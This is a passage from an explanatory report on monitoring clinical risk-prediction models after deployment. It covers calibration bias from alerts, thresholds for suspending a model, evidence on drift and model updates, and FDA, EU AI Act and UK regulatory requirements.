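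The ward model's outcomes are known after a day, but one day's count is too small to judge calibration. Suppose the model predicts 8 deteriorations a day among the 940 patients for whom it sends no alert. Twelve in one day could easily be chance. If that rate continues for a week, there will be 84 deteriorations instead of the expected 56, an excess of nearly four standard deviations. The hospital should make the same comparison for each band of data age, which takes longer because the counts are smaller.

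An alert that leads to successful treatment can be counted as a false alarm, which makes the model look less accurate. In the earlier example, 12 of the ward model's 60 alerts were correct and it missed 8 patients. Suppose that treatment after the alerts prevents 4 of the 12 deteriorations. The records now show 8 correct alerts out of 60, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 20% to 13%, and sensitivity from 60% to 50%. If analysts recalibrate the model on these records, they will lower the predicted risks of the patients whom the alerts helped, and some of those patients will then fall below the threshold and get no alert.

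Alerts can also bias the apparent positive predictive value upward. The model's outcome includes transfer to intensive care, and an alert may lead a cautious doctor to transfer a patient who would have stayed well on the ward. Six such transfers among the 48 false alerts would raise it from 20% to 30%.

Calibration is safest to check among released scores below the alert threshold, because the system sent nothing that could change those patients' care. For higher risks, the hospital can compare current results with those from a silent trial before launch. It could also hold back a small random share of alerts, but that is hard to justify when the model is thought to save lives. If analysts use withheld scores for comparison, they need to know from the log which fallback each patient received. Staff never saw those scores, but an abstention that leads to a new blood test can also prevent a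 deterioration.

### When to suspend the model

The signals differ in how quickly they appear and in how much of the system they call into question.

| Signal | Earliest detection | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's input past its shelf life | Immediately | Withhold that score |
| No specimens from the laboratory | 6 to 36 minutes | Use the fallback for every score that needs laboratory results |
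| Abstention rate outside its limits | An hour or more | Find the cause, and suspend if the selector is faulty |
| Input shift while data are fresh | Days | Review the predictions, but keep the model running |
| Too many deteriorations after low scores | About a week | Recalibrate or suspend |

Suspending a model also means losing its correct alerts, so the hospital should compare the model with the fallback. At an alert threshold of 10%, net benefit is zero when 10% of alerts are correct. If the ward model's positive predictive value really fell from 20% to 10%, patients would on balance be no better off than with no alerts. If it fell only to 15%, the model would still be worth running unless the fallback did better.

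Suspension can be limited to some patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes an adaptive trial that stops an algorithm for a subgroup if signs of harm appear. Those patients return to standard care while the developers retrain the algorithm on newly collected data, and the trial then resumes for them. The pause also helps calibration because no alerts influence outcomes during it.

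Some measured shifts do not justify pausing a model. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The data covered about 370,000 hospital cases. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not change significantly, and alerts did not surge during the COVID-19 pandemic.

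A calibration error can be harmless if it doesn't move patients across the alert threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 60% gets an alert either way, but a patient with a predicted risk of 7% and a true risk of 12% misses one. A shift in calibration is therefore a reason to check net benefit before switching anything off.

The German result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Sepsis and delirium each affected only about 1–2% of patients, so the study could have missed a real loss of benefit. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, the company behind the models. The study also used stored records, in which no data arrive late. Its background section mentions a hospital that had the opposite experience and shut down a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

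### After an update

A suspended model usually returns in a retrained version, which can produce a different output for the same patient. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring for these differences and tests its measures on data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model in that test predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high glucose in a week, each lasting at least three hours.

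The team split four datasets into six periods and compared ways of updating the model. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 both for never retraining and for retraining only on the latest period. Using only the latest data also made predictions less stable and tended to widen differences between groups. Up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one model version to the next. None of these models is accurate enough to rely on, but the same measures apply to better ones.

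For each new week of data, the framework calculates the average distance to the most similar training examples. It abstains when that distance is among the largest, withholding at most about 5% of predictions. Abstaining generally improved accuracy on the remaining predictions, but not in every group. The table shows the share of participants for whom the system withheld predictions for more than 10% of weeks.

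| | Share with frequent abstention |
|---|---|
| Lower / higher household income | 8.4% / 5.3% |
| Lower / higher caregiver education | 8.0% / 5.5% |
| Younger / older | 7.9% / 4.8% |
| Girls / boys | 6.8% / 5.9% |

An overall rate of 5% would hide the difference by income. The figures for girls and boys conflict with the paper's statement that the system abstained more often for boys, so these figures are best left out of any conclusion.

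After each update, the hospital has to reset its own monitoring too. The new version may give lactate a different weight, which would change how often a new result alters the decision and make the old control limits on abstention invalid. The hospital can run both versions side by side for a few weeks, showing staff only the old version's scores, to set new limits and measure a flip rate before anyone relies on the new scores.

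### What regulators ask for

Regulators encourage monitoring, but Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) that neither the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor European authorities specify how to detect a decline in performance.

In the United States, FDA guidance from August 2025 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new submission. The guidance is not legally binding. It covers changes to the model, whereas a feed failure changes only the data.

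The FDA has little information on how models perform after release. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices that found gradual deterioration doesn't count as a reportable event. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the agency could not assess authorised models in real use. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, was planning a registry for hospitals to share local results.

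The FDA never reviews some widely used models. Epic's sepsis model was subject only to hospitals' own oversight because Epic supplied it as decision support software, according to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant. Federal certification rules for health record software cover some of these tools. One such rule, HTI-1, finalised in December 2023, requires certified software to give users information about the predictive tools its developer supplies, including how each tool was validated and how its validity is monitored. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing much of this requirement.

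In the European Union, a model that qualifies as a medical device falls under the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires manufacturers to monitor devices after release. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor them in use, and Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires hospitals to monitor how the system operates, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Six months is short for tracking feed failures, since a hospital with one major failure a year could delete the logs of one before the next occurs. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

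Britain may go further. Its medicines regulator has published 44 recommendations. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that they include continuous monitoring after approval and powers to withdraw products that stop working well. No hospital or manufacturer has to follow them yet.

None of these general provisions mentions data age or abstention. The AI Act comes closest on inputs. Article 26 requires hospitals that control the input data to ensure they are relevant to the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that a 14-hour-old lactate result is not relevant to a patient's risk over the next day, but the article sets no age limit. The FDA's rules for automated glucose controllers are more concrete and require treatment to stay safe when communication is lost. A hospital that wants the same assurance for a ward model has to write age limits, the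 fallback and access to the logs into its vendor contract.
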